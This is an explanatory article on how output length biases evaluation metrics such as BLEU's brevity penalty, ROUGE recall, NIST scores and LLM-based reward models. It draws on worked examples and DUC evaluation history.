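# Length effects in summarization and translation metrics, from BLEU and ROUGE to learned reward models

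## What do overlap metrics count, and where does length enter?

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that scores a machine translation or machine-written summary, usually by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same source. The best known are BLEU (2002), for translation, and ROUGE (2004), for summarization. Both count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share, so researchers call them overlap metrics. These counts depend on length, because a longer text has more chances to contain words from the human version and also more chances to contain wrong ones. A score can therefore rise or fall with the number of words while the quality of the writing stays the same. Today's learned scoring models have the same problem.

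### Why researchers wanted automatic scores

Human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, but developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. The ratings couldn't be reused either, because each new version of a system produced new sentences. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and two colleagues at IBM proposed paying for good human translations once and using a program to measure how close each later machine output came to them.

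Manual evaluation was also a bottleneck in summarization. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large summarization evaluation sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. He adapted BLEU's idea of counting shared word sequences to summaries.

### Candidates, references and n-grams

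The candidate is the machine output being evaluated, and the reference is the human-written translation or summary the program compares it with. An evaluation may use several references per source because most sentences have more than one good translation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two.

In an example from Lin, the reference "police killed the gunman" contains four unigrams and three bigrams ("police killed", "killed the", "the gunman"). The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three of the unigrams and one of the bigrams. The program compares only strings of letters, so it finds the same number of matches in "the gunman kill police", which reports the opposite event. Longer n-grams make the count more sensitive to word order, so Papineni and colleagues took single-word matches as a sign that a translation had the right content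 and longer matches as a sign that it was fluent.

BLEU limits the credit for each word to the number of times that a reference contains it. Without this limit, a candidate that consists of "the" seven times would score seven matches out of seven against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the candidate scores two out of seven. Turian, Shen and Melamed, in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, reached a similar result by pairing off words so that each word in either text takes part in at most one match. With a single reference, the number of matches therefore cannot exceed the length of the shorter text.

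### Precision, recall and F1

Let m be the number of matching words, c the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Then:

precision = m / c

recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. Both can also be computed over longer n-grams instead of single words. BLEU is based on precision, with a penalty for short output, and the basic form of ROUGE is based on recall.

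All of these measures came from document retrieval, where precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The textbook section *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* explains why the arithmetic mean is unsuitable. A search engine that returns every document in the collection has 100% recall, so the arithmetic mean of its precision and recall is at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.02%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so high recall alone cannot produce a high F1.

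Length enters F1 through the denominator of the short form, 2m / (c + r). Van Rijsbergen's *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook on information retrieval, reaches the same quantity by counting unmatched items. It divides the number of items that belong to only one of the two sets by the combined size of both, and F1 is one minus that fraction. Every unmatched word therefore counts against the candidate, whether it is extra in the candidate or missing from it.

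### Three candidates of different length

In this example, three candidates share a 10-word reference. Candidate A has 5 words, all of which match. Candidate B has 10 words, 8 of which match. Candidate C has 20 words, 9 of which match. The length ratio is the candidate's length divided by the reference's.

| Candidate | Words | Matches | Length ratio | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
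| A | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

C ranks first on recall, A on precision and B on F1, although all three scores are computed from the same matches.

The reason is that recall divides by the length of the reference, which is the same for every candidate. Appending words to a candidate can add matches but never remove them, so recall either rises or stays the same. Suppose C is B with ten more words at the end, only one of which matches the reference. Recall still rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Only precision reflects the nine unmatched words, falling from 0.80 to 0.45.

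Precision divides by the candidate's own length, so it favors shorter candidates. Deleting a word that matches nothing leaves m unchanged and makes c smaller, which raises precision. A system doesn't know in advance which of its words will match, but it may have some idea of which are doubtful. Removing a word raises expected precision whenever that word's chance of matching is below the candidate's average. Precision can rise even when a system also deletes correct words. To get from B to A, a system could delete two wrong words and three of the eight correct ones, and its precision would rise to 1.00.

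A useless candidate can score perfectly on either precision or recall. Turian and colleagues noted that a candidate containing only "the" can have a precision of 1, and that a candidate containing every word in the vocabulary has a recall of 1. Papineni and colleagues gave a similar example for precision, the two-word translation "of the" for a sentence that their human translators rendered in 16 words or more. Both words and the bigram they form occur in a reference, so the candidate has perfect unigram and bigram precision.

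Retrieval researchers had seen this problem decades earlier, with the number of returned documents in place of the number of words. Van Rijsbergen quotes a 1967 report by Swets, who wanted a measure of effectiveness that would not be "confounded by the relative willingness of the system to emit items". Retrieval researchers could partly avoid the problem because a search engine that ranks its documents can return the top ten, fifty or thousand, and the evaluator can plot precision against recall over the whole range. A summarizer normally produces one text of one length, which gives only one point on such a curve.

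### From one output to a whole test set

Researchers usually report one score for a system over hundreds of sentences or documents. They can average the scores of the individual outputs or, as BLEU does, pool the outputs by dividing total matches by total length. Pooling gives longer outputs more weight. If one system had produced A, B and C for three different sources, each with a 10-word reference, its average precision would be 0.75. Its pooled precision would be 22 matches in 35 words, or 0.63, because the 20-word output would have four times the weight of the 5-word output. The pooled length ratio would be 35 to 30, about 1.17, which doesn't show that one output was half as long as its reference and another twice as long.

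A metric that works for a test set may also fail on a single sentence. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores badly if every reference reads "economy of East Asia", and they relied on such accidents averaging out. Over 500 sentences, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges. But the comparison covered only five "systems", two of which were human translators far ahead of the three machines, and a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Turian and colleagues, with ten candidate translations from Chinese, found much weaker agreement between metrics and judges on short texts, partly because the judges disagreed with one another. The two judges who agreed least had a rank correlation of only 0.019 between their adequacy ratings of the same 227 sentences.

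Averaging scores over a test set evens out a system's luck in matching the reference's synonyms, but it doesn't remove a metric's length bias, because a system that writes long outputs tends to do so throughout the set.

### Yardstick and training objective

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to help developers compare two versions of a system and keep the one that scores higher. They argued that chance effects of wording cancel out because BLEU scores every system the same way. For length, this argument holds only if the systems produce outputs of similar length. Otherwise, part of the score difference may come from length. The scoring can't have influenced those lengths, however, because the outputs were written first.

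When a metric becomes a training objective, training adjusts the system in any way that raises its score. Training on recall alone would push outputs toward C, and training on precision alone would push them toward A. There is no sharp line between evaluating with a metric and training on it, since a team that tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores highest is also optimizing the metric, only more slowly.

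Later systems replaced the word count in this role with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give an output a numerical score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post represents the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one.

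Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores more highly. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to their choices, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizer toward higher scores. The term has since come to be used more loosely, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some related methods learn directly from the preference data without a separate reward model.

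An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the prompt contains a news article, a summary, a criterion such as coherence or relevance, and an instruction to return one whole number from 1 to 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes other prompts that present two outputs side by side or supply a reference answer.

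### When a length effect is a length bias

Candidate C has higher recall than B and twice as many words. Whether this is a fault in the measure depends on what the extra words contain. A length effect is any change in a score that goes with output length, and a length bias is the part of that effect that does not reflect quality. If the ninth match in C is the name of a victim whom B leaves out, C covers more and some of its advantage reflects quality. The advantage is bias if the ninth match is only an "of" that happens to appear in ten words of padding.

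A score alone can't show whether a metric is responding to length or to quality, so an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for reward models with grade-school math problems, where an answer stays correct however long its explanation. They had a language model rewrite correct answers averaging about 171 words into verbose ones of about 477, then checked whether the reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one as often as before. Their stated goal was that length should not affect scores once correctness is fixed. They did not require long and short answers to score equally in general.

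In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) lengthened GPT-4's answers without adding information by repeating them three times, then had GPT-4 judge them against ordinary answers. The repeated text won less than half of the comparisons. When they asked instead for detailed answers, which contained more information, the win rate rose. The judge's preference in this test therefore did not depend on word count alone. With word overlap, repeating B three times leaves recall at 0.80 but cuts precision to 0.27, if the ten words of the reference are all different.

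Summaries, unlike math problems, have no answer key. Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor in judgments of summary quality. They add that the target length is part of the task, since a shorter or longer summary may be better depending on how one weighs conciseness against coverage. A reader who wants the news in one line is right to prefer A, while a reader who needs every detail may put up with C. Neither precision nor recall takes into account which reader the summary is for.

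## Why did ROUGE favour longer summaries, and what did fixed length limits do about it?

ROUGE is based on recall, so in its original form it ranks the 20-word candidate C above the 10-word candidate B, even though nine of C's ten extra words match nothing. The organizers of DUC avoided most of this problem by giving every system the same length limit.

*Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (Lin and Hovy, 2003) tested BLEU's procedure on summaries a year before ROUGE appeared. It found that counts of shared single words agreed well with human ratings, but that applying BLEU directly didn't always give good results. ROUGE divides the number of shared n-grams by a different total than BLEU does.

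### The ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L formulas

Lin defined ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the n-gram, as:

ROUGE-N = Σ Count_match(n-gram) / Σ Count(n-gram)

Both sums run over all the n-grams in the reference summaries. Count is the number of times an n-gram occurs in a reference, and Count_match is the number of those occurrences that the candidate matches. For a single reference of r words, the denominator is r when N is 1 and r − 1 when N is 2. The candidate's length, c, doesn't appear in the formula, so extra words that match nothing don't lower the score.

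More references make ROUGE's denominator larger, but it stays the same for every system. In practice, Lin's program compares the candidate with one reference at a time and keeps the highest score, and the denominator still doesn't include the candidate's length.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. The reference "police killed the gunman" has three such words in common with "police kill the gunman" and only two with "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L can therefore tell these two candidates apart, while a count of shared bigrams can't. If L is the length of the longest common subsequence, then:

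R = L / r

P = L / c

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision, and β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 the formula gives F1. As β grows, the terms containing β² outweigh the others, and the score approaches R × P / P, which is just R. DUC used a very large β, so only recall counted.

Candidates B and C show the effect, if their matching words come in the same order as in the reference. B has a recall and a precision of 0.80, so its score is 0.80 whatever the value of β. C scores 0.60 with β = 1, 0.75 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 10, and it scores higher than B once β exceeds about 2.65. ROUGE-L could therefore already penalize excess length, but DUC's setting of β removed the penalty.

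For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matching words. In Lin's example, one candidate sentence matches two words of a five-word reference sentence and another matches three, but they share one of those words, so together they cover four of the five. With DUC's setting, adding a sentence therefore can't lower the score.

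### Length budgets at DUC

Every DUC evaluation from 2001 to 2004 set target lengths. The table separates summaries of one news article from summaries of about ten articles on the same topic. An abstract is a summary in the writer's own words, and an extract consists of sentences copied from the articles.

| Year | One article | Set of articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 100 words | 50, 100, 200 or 400 words |
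| 2002 | 100 words | 10, 50, 100 or 200 words for abstracts; 200 or 400 for extracts |
| 2003 | 10 words | 100 words |
| 2004 | 75 bytes | 665 bytes |

If a candidate has exactly as many words as its reference, c equals r, and precision, recall and F1 all equal m / r, so the value of β makes no difference. Padding can also lower the score, because each useless word takes up space that a matching word could have filled, so systems can only raise their scores by choosing better content.

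A length limit helps only if someone enforces it. Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, reported that NIST's own baselines, simple programs that copied the opening of an article, ran up to 15 words over the target because they never cut a sentence short. Enforcement became stricter when ROUGE arrived. According to Over and Yen (2004), in *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, the organizers ran ROUGE with an option that cut both the candidates and the references at 75 or 665 bytes before counting matches. In *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* (2005), NIST announced that the organizers would truncate all summaries to 250 words before evaluating them.

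Truncation works well on candidate C, because a 10-word limit turns it back into B and lowers its recall from 0.90 to 0.80. But it doesn't change A, which has only five words, so A's recall stays at 0.50. A system built to maximize recall should therefore fill its whole budget, even if it has already covered everything important.

### Human scores and the bonus for brevity

Lin tested ROUGE by checking whether it ranked systems as human judges did. The human scores also measured recall. Evaluators split a human-written summary into short units, roughly clauses. For each unit, a judge marked the sentences in the candidate summary that expressed some of the same facts, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences covered, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The candidate's coverage score was the average over all units.

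Over and Yen reported that on the 2004 task of summarizing article sets, ROUGE-1 (the single-word version) had a correlation of 0.84 with coverage across the systems' main entries. This is good evidence that ROUGE could detect relevant content in summaries of similar length. We can infer little from it about how ROUGE would treat systems whose summaries differed in length, because the length limit kept the summaries close in length, and neither coverage nor ROUGE subtracts anything for irrelevant sentences.

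NIST did try to correct the human scores for length. In 2002 it reported length-adjusted coverage alongside the plain score, using this formula from Over and Liggett:

length-adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Brevity is zero if the summary is at least the target length. Otherwise it is (target length − actual length) / target length. This is the opposite of BLEU's penalty for short output.

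The bonus was so large that a system could raise its score by dropping half of its content. With a target of 100 words, a 100-word summary with 30% coverage scores 0.20, while a 50-word summary with 15% coverage scores 0.27. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty summary a score of 0.33, and a full-length summary would need 50% coverage to equal it. The best system on the 2004 article-set task reached 30%. Over and Liggett thought the adjustment seemed to work, in that it rewarded shorter summaries, but added that the right size for the bonus depended on the application.

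Length-adjusted coverage was still among the official results in 2003. *MEAD ReDUCs* (Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2003), a paper by a participating team from the University of Michigan, described it as rewarding summaries below the target length and penalizing the rest. The formula was based on a fixed assumption about how much coverage a reader would give up for a shorter text, and it changed the order of some systems. On the task of summarizing news events, system 20 had a mean coverage of 0.26 and system 22 had 0.22, but after the adjustment system 22 led by 0.178 to 0.166. System 22's summaries averaged about two sentences, compared with three for system 20.

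The 2004 overview defined only plain coverage. Judges could still object to padding through a separate question about how much useless, confusing or repetitive text they would remove if editing the summary. ROUGE has no equivalent. NIST had planned to evaluate four of that year's five tasks with ROUGE alone, but the organizers added human judgments for one of the four to learn more about what the ROUGE scores meant.

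### One system with three published scores

A common length limit also has to be applied the same way each time, and researchers who later reused the DUC data didn't always do this. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (2014), Hong, Conroy and colleagues looked up the published scores of CLASSY 04, the best official entry on the 2004 article-set task. Three papers reported its ROUGE-1 recall as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%.

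All three numbers are ROUGE-1 recall, so the difference can't come from the length of the n-grams or from someone reporting precision or F1 instead. Three other options remain:

- Researchers can count function words such as "the" and "of" or leave them out.
- They can reduce words to their stems, so that "killed" matches "kill", or compare them as written.
- They can score the whole summary, cut it to 100 words, or cut it to 665 bytes.

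Hong and colleagues attributed the differences to these settings but didn't match each setting to a paper, so their figures don't show how much of the 8.3-point gap is due to truncation. When they rescored CLASSY 04 with summaries cut to 100 words, stemming on and function words included, it got 37.6%. The two higher published scores are within 1.5 points of this, a difference that another length limit could plausibly explain. The 30.8% score is almost seven points lower, and leaving out function words seems a more likely cause there, because they are easy to match and removing them usually lowers the score.

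Even the choice between 100 words and 665 bytes matters. NIST derived the byte limit from the previous year's human summaries, counting letters, spaces and punctuation. About 110 words fit into 665 bytes if they average five letters plus a space, but only 95 fit if they average six letters plus a space. Hong and colleagues noted that this variation had a noticeable effect on ROUGE scores, especially recall. For their own comparison, they cut all summaries at 100 words, sometimes in the middle of the last sentence.

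With the settings fixed, the 12 systems they tested had ROUGE-1 scores between 35.3% and 39.8%, a range about half as wide as the gap between CLASSY 04's published scores. The lowest of the 12 was FreqSum, a simple baseline that picks sentences containing frequent words. A researcher who compared FreqSum's 35.3% with CLASSY 04's published 30.8% would conclude that FreqSum beat the best system of 2004 by 4.5 points, although it scored 2.3 points lower under identical settings.

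### Should every summary have the same length?

A drawback of a fixed length limit is that readers don't all want the same length. The DUC organizers initially thought that users should be able to control the length of a summary, which was one reason they tested several lengths in 2001 and 2002 (Over, Dang and Harman, 2007, *DUC in context*).

*A Large-Scale Multi-Length Headline Corpus for Analyzing Length-Constrained Headline Generation Model Evaluation* (Hitomi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2019) studied the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, whose editors write up to three digital headlines for the same article. Digital signs allow 10 characters, small phone screens 13, and the desktop website 26. Cutting the longest headline down doesn't produce a good short one. The full 26-character headlines contained 82% of the words in the 10-character headlines, but their first 10 characters contained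 only 29%. Truncation therefore makes scores comparable but doesn't show how well a system could write a shorter text when asked.

A length budget is meant to make systems comparable by holding length fixed. Changing the scoring formula doesn't fully replace a budget, since even F1 varies with length, as Sun, Shapira and colleagues found in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length*. But systems only need the same budget within each comparison, so an evaluation can run the same systems at 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, as DUC did in 2001.

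DUC stopped writing references at several lengths after 2002 because it was expensive and the extra lengths seemed to add little. Over, Dang and Harman reported that scores generally fell as the target length got shorter, but that the systems' relative performance hardly changed.

Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, re-examined the data and disagreed. In the 2001 human rankings, the correlation between the systems' order at 50 words and at 400 was only 0.61. The system that came first at 50 words was sixth at both 200 and 400. Some of this movement is probably noise, because many DUC systems were close in quality and, in Over and Liggett's analysis of the 2002 scores, the variance not explained by system or article set was 2.5 times as large at 50 words as at 200. Still, a correlation of 0.61 is too low to assume that the best system at one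 length will be the best at another.

Shapira and colleagues then asked whether testing summaries of several lengths requires references of several lengths. They used the 2001 and 2002 data, the only sets they knew of with references, system summaries and human scores at multiple lengths. They scored each summary against references of its own length, as DUC had done, and again against references of a single length used for all summaries. They then checked which method agreed better with the human coverage scores.

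A single set of short references worked about as well as references of matching length. For the 2001 systems, ROUGE-1 with three references of matching length had an average correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The correlation was 0.87 with 50-word references throughout and 0.82 with 400-word references. The result also held after the researchers left out the two or three worst systems, which narrowed the spread in quality. Very short references were less reliable. In the 2002 data, using only 10-word references lowered the average correlation for ROUGE-2, which counts bigrams, from 0.86 to 0.76.

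This removes much of the cost argument against testing several lengths, but the correlations only compare systems writing to the same target length. A 50-word summary's score still isn't directly comparable with a 400-word summary's, since recall against a fixed reference tends to rise with length. Shapira and colleagues suggested measuring how much recall a system gains for each additional word. One system in their data gained little beyond 200 words, and they suggested that a developer might stop its summaries there.

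The way NIST made its references may also have helped. In 2002 its analysts wrote a 200-word abstract, then cut and reworded it to make the shorter ones, so the short and long references shared much of their content. Headlines written for different displays can differ more. Hitomi and colleagues concluded that the longest reference could still evaluate existing headline systems adequately, but found cases where it would miss good short headlines. For an article about Toyota, the two short headlines said "electric cars" for all models, while the longest said that Toyota would have no models with only an engine by about 2025. Because the longest contained neither "electric cars" nor "all", a system that produced the editors' own short headline would get no credit for those words.

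## How does BLEU's brevity penalty work, and how was it exploited?

DUC controlled length by giving every summarizer the same limit. Translations can't share a fixed limit because the proper length of each depends on its source sentence, so BLEU's formula has to account for length. Because BLEU is based on precision, it favors short output, the opposite of ROUGE's problem. Without a correction, it would rank the 5-word candidate A above the 10-word candidate B. The brevity penalty stops a system from writing short output throughout a test set, but not from writing some outputs too short and others too long.

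### Four precisions and the trouble with recall

BLEU computes precision for n-grams of each length from one to four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues chose this mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect single-word precision. In one of their examples, a good translation of a Chinese sentence matched 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 bigrams, while a poor one matched 8 of its 14 words but only 1 of its 13 bigrams.

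When there are several references, an n-gram can match any of them, and BLEU clips the credit for it at its highest count in any single reference. The two-word candidate "of the" still has perfect precision after clipping.

Precision is usually paired with recall, but Papineni and colleagues thought recall would be misleading with several references. They imagined a sentence with three good translations: "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains all five distinct words in the references, while "I always do" contains only three. Recall over all the references would therefore be higher for the worse translation, because a good translator picks only one of the synonyms.

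Single-word precision doesn't penalize the bad candidate either, because each of its five words appears in some reference. Only precision on longer n-grams does, because two of the candidate's four bigrams, "always invariably" and "invariably perpetually", appear in no reference.

Papineni and colleagues considered aligning the references to find synonyms, so that a program could compute recall over concepts instead of words. They decided that this was too complicated, because the references also differ in length, word order and syntax, so they compared lengths instead. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, calls the same idea "recall on length" and illustrates it with a one-word translation, which must be bad if every reference has ten words or more.

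### The brevity penalty formula

Let c be the total length of the candidates in a test set and r the total length of the references. The brevity penalty, BP, is:

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for bigrams, and so on. The penalty is 0.895 at a length ratio of 0.9, 0.779 at 0.8 and 0.368 at 0.5. For "of the", whose shortest reference has 16 words, the penalty is exp(−7), or about 0.0009. Papineni called the penalty a "cheating detector" in *Machine Translation Evaluation*.

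The brevity penalty does not apply to outputs longer than the reference. Papineni and colleagues argued that precision already lowers the score of these outputs, so a second penalty was unnecessary.

The three candidates from the opening section show the result. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses only single-word precision.

| Candidate | Length ratio | Precision | BP | Precision × BP | F1 |
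|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

B now ranks first, as it does on F1, but A falls from first place to last. A's score of 0.37 is lower than its recall of 0.50. Multiplying precision by the length ratio gives recall, since m/c × c/r = m/r, and the brevity penalty is always below the length ratio when the output is shorter than the reference. For a long output such as C, the score equals precision.

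For a fixed number of matching words, the product of precision and BP is highest when the candidate is exactly as long as the reference. Deleting the two wrong words from B leaves eight words that all match, which raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.89 but slightly lowers the BLEU-style score, from 0.80 to 0.78. The penalty therefore encourages systems to pad short outputs to the reference length, even with wrong words.

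### Why BLEU adds up lengths over the test set

BLEU adds up all the candidate lengths and all the reference lengths, then computes a single penalty from the totals. Papineni and colleagues chose this over averaging per-sentence penalties because they wanted to allow some freedom at the sentence level, and averaging would punish small deviations harshly in short sentences. Leaving one word out of a 5-word sentence gives a penalty of 0.779, while leaving one out of a 20-word sentence gives 0.949.

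This is reasonable only if sentences run a little long or short at random.

### Closest, shortest or average reference?

When a sentence has several references of different lengths, researchers have to choose which length counts towards r. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) lists this choice among several settings that researchers often leave unstated. It makes no difference when there is only one reference, which is the most common case.

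*Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) described three definitions of reference length, each with an odd consequence. Papineni and colleagues used the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate. In their example, the references had 12, 15 and 17 words, and they wanted a 12-word candidate to escape the penalty because one human translation was equally short. The table applies all three definitions to that example, treating the sentence as the whole test set.

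| Candidate length | BP, closest | BP, shortest | BP, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.627 |
| 12 words | 1 | 1 | 0.801 |
| 13 words | 1 | 1 | 0.880 |
| 14 words | 0.931 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 15 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When BLEU's brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length, a shorter output can get a better length score than a longer one. For example, if the references have 12 and 15 words, a 14-word candidate is penalized because it is shorter than the closest reference, which has 15 words. Deleting one word from the candidate removes the penalty because the 12-word reference is then the closest.

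This can't happen when the penalty uses the shortest reference length, but the penalty then becomes more lenient as an evaluator adds references. If a fourth translator wrote only nine words, a 9-word candidate would also receive no penalty. If the penalty uses the average reference length, 14.7 words here, a candidate that exactly copies the 12-word reference loses 20% of its score.

NIST's scoring script for translation used the shortest reference for years, and Chiang and colleagues made the same choice because it was then the most common. According to its comments, a later version of the script, *mteval v13a*, uses the closest reference by default and offers the shortest as an option to reproduce earlier versions. Two laboratories could therefore get different BLEU scores for the same translations if they ran different versions of the script.

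Adding references can raise BLEU substantially, even apart from length, because each one gives the candidate more n-grams to match. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* reports that one English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, on the usual 0-to-100 scale.

### NIST's own penalty

NIST also developed its own metric, called the NIST score, with a different penalty. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, explained that he wanted to keep the protection against gaming while reducing the effect of small differences in length. The formula is:

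NIST penalty = exp(β × log²(min(c/r, 1)))

Here r is based on the average reference length. Doddington set β so that the penalty equals 0.5 when the output is two-thirds as long as the reference, which makes β about −4.22. Because the formula squares the logarithm, it lowers the score only slightly for small shortfalls in length but sharply for large ones.

| Length ratio | BLEU penalty | NIST penalty |
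|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.954 |
| 0.8 | 0.779 | 0.811 |
| 0.67 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.132 |

The slides of NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) call an early version of this penalty "gentler" than BLEU's. The published formula is gentler only above a length ratio of about 0.76, but most serious translation systems stay within that range, so the description is fair for them. Under this formula, Candidate A would keep only 13% of its score at half the length of its reference.

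Doddington's NIST score also gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the references, so a system gains less from the common phrases that are easiest to match.

Neither change affects how lengths add up across sentences. The NIST penalty, like BLEU's, does not depend on which words are missing. A short translation gets the same penalty whether it leaves out the main verb or "very".

### The case for measuring recall

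Several researchers thought a length penalty was a poor substitute for recall. They first had to answer the objection about synonyms.

Turian and colleagues did this by matching the candidate against all the references together and capping the number of matches at the average reference length. In the "always, invariably, perpetually" example, the cap reduces the bad candidate's five matches to three. Its recall is then 3/3 and its precision 3/5, for an F1 of 0.75, while "I always do" gets 1.00. This method doesn't require identifying the three adverbs as synonyms.

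METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) uses a simpler solution. It compares the candidate with one reference at a time and keeps the best score, so a candidate cannot gain by combining words from different references. Lin's ROUGE program does the same for summaries.

The experimental evidence favored recall, but it came from few systems. Turian and colleagues found that F1 over single words ranked systems more accurately than BLEU or the NIST score on translations from Chinese, though the metrics hardly differed on translations from Arabic. Part of the advantage on Chinese may have come from using single words rather than from measuring recall. The researchers suggested that long n-grams were unhelpful because none of the systems handled English syntax well, and because stock phrases such as "Xinhua News Agency" earned extra credit.

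Banerjee and Lavie compared metrics with human ratings of seven Chinese–English systems. Their results separate the two factors somewhat better, because precision, recall and F1 all use single words:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.752 |
| BLEU | 0.817 |
| NIST score | 0.892 |
| Recall | 0.941 |
| F1 | 0.948 |
| METEOR | 0.964 |

Recall alone did much better than precision alone, and better than BLEU with its brevity penalty. With only seven systems, the differences among the last three rows are too small to mean much. Lavie, Sagae and Jayaraman (2004), in *The significance of recall in automatic metrics for MT evaluation*, had reported that agreement with human judges was highest when almost all the weight was on recall.

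METEOR follows this advice. Before a deduction for scattered matches, it combines precision P and recall R as 10PR / (R + 9P), which is the ROUGE-L formula with β = 3. The padded candidate C overtakes B at β = 2.65, so this formula puts C slightly ahead, at 0.82 to B's 0.80. Weighting recall heavily thus solves BLEU's problem with short outputs but introduces some of ROUGE's problem with long ones. The comparison of seven systems could show whether this matters only if one of them padded its output.

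Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, tested what the brevity penalty contributes by removing it. They measured how often each metric agreed with human judges about which of two translations of a sentence was better, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means as many disagreements as agreements. Without the penalty, BLEU's agreement fell from 0.212 to 0.188. When they replaced precision with recall in the same formula, removing the penalty raised agreement from 0.194 to 0.239. Recall already penalizes missing words, so a brevity penalty penalizes them twice.

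### Long outputs that pay for short ones

The examples so far concern either one sentence or a system whose output is consistently short. Chiang and colleagues showed what can happen when lengths vary within a test set.

Chiang and colleagues described three cases from their own work in which BLEU gave "questionable or even absurd" results when comparing versions of the same system. Earlier critics had found that BLEU could be unreliable when comparing very different kinds of systems, such as statistical and rule-based ones, but its defenders could reply that Papineni and colleagues had designed it for the narrower use.

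They traced most of the trouble to BLEU's lack of a property they called decomposability. A metric is decomposable by sentence if improving one translation always raises the overall score and making one worse always lowers it. BLEU fails this test partly because it pools lengths across sentences, so a translation that is five words too long makes up for another that is five words too short. With true recall, a sentence can't contribute more than 100%, however long its translation is. Pooled precision has a related weakness, because the total depends on how a system divides its words among sentences.

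#### Two versions that each beat the other

The first case involves a sign test, which some researchers used to check whether a small difference in BLEU was more than chance. The test counts the sentences on which one system beats the other. Because BLEU isn't designed for single sentences, the test replaces one sentence in the baseline's complete output with the other system's version and checks whether the BLEU score of the whole set goes up. It then restores the original sentence and moves on to the next.

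Chiang and colleagues compared two versions of one system. One had a BLEU score of 29.6 and a length ratio of 1.02, and the other scored 29.3 with a ratio of 0.97. According to the sign test, each version was significantly better than the other.

This happens because the brevity penalty for each replacement depends on the baseline's total length. Suppose a baseline's translations of 1,000 sentences are on average half a word longer than their references. The whole set is then about 500 words too long, so a single replacement can be much too short without causing a penalty. The test makes 1,000 replacements separately, each starting from the original baseline, so each has the same 500-word surplus. Making all the replacements at once would use up that surplus.

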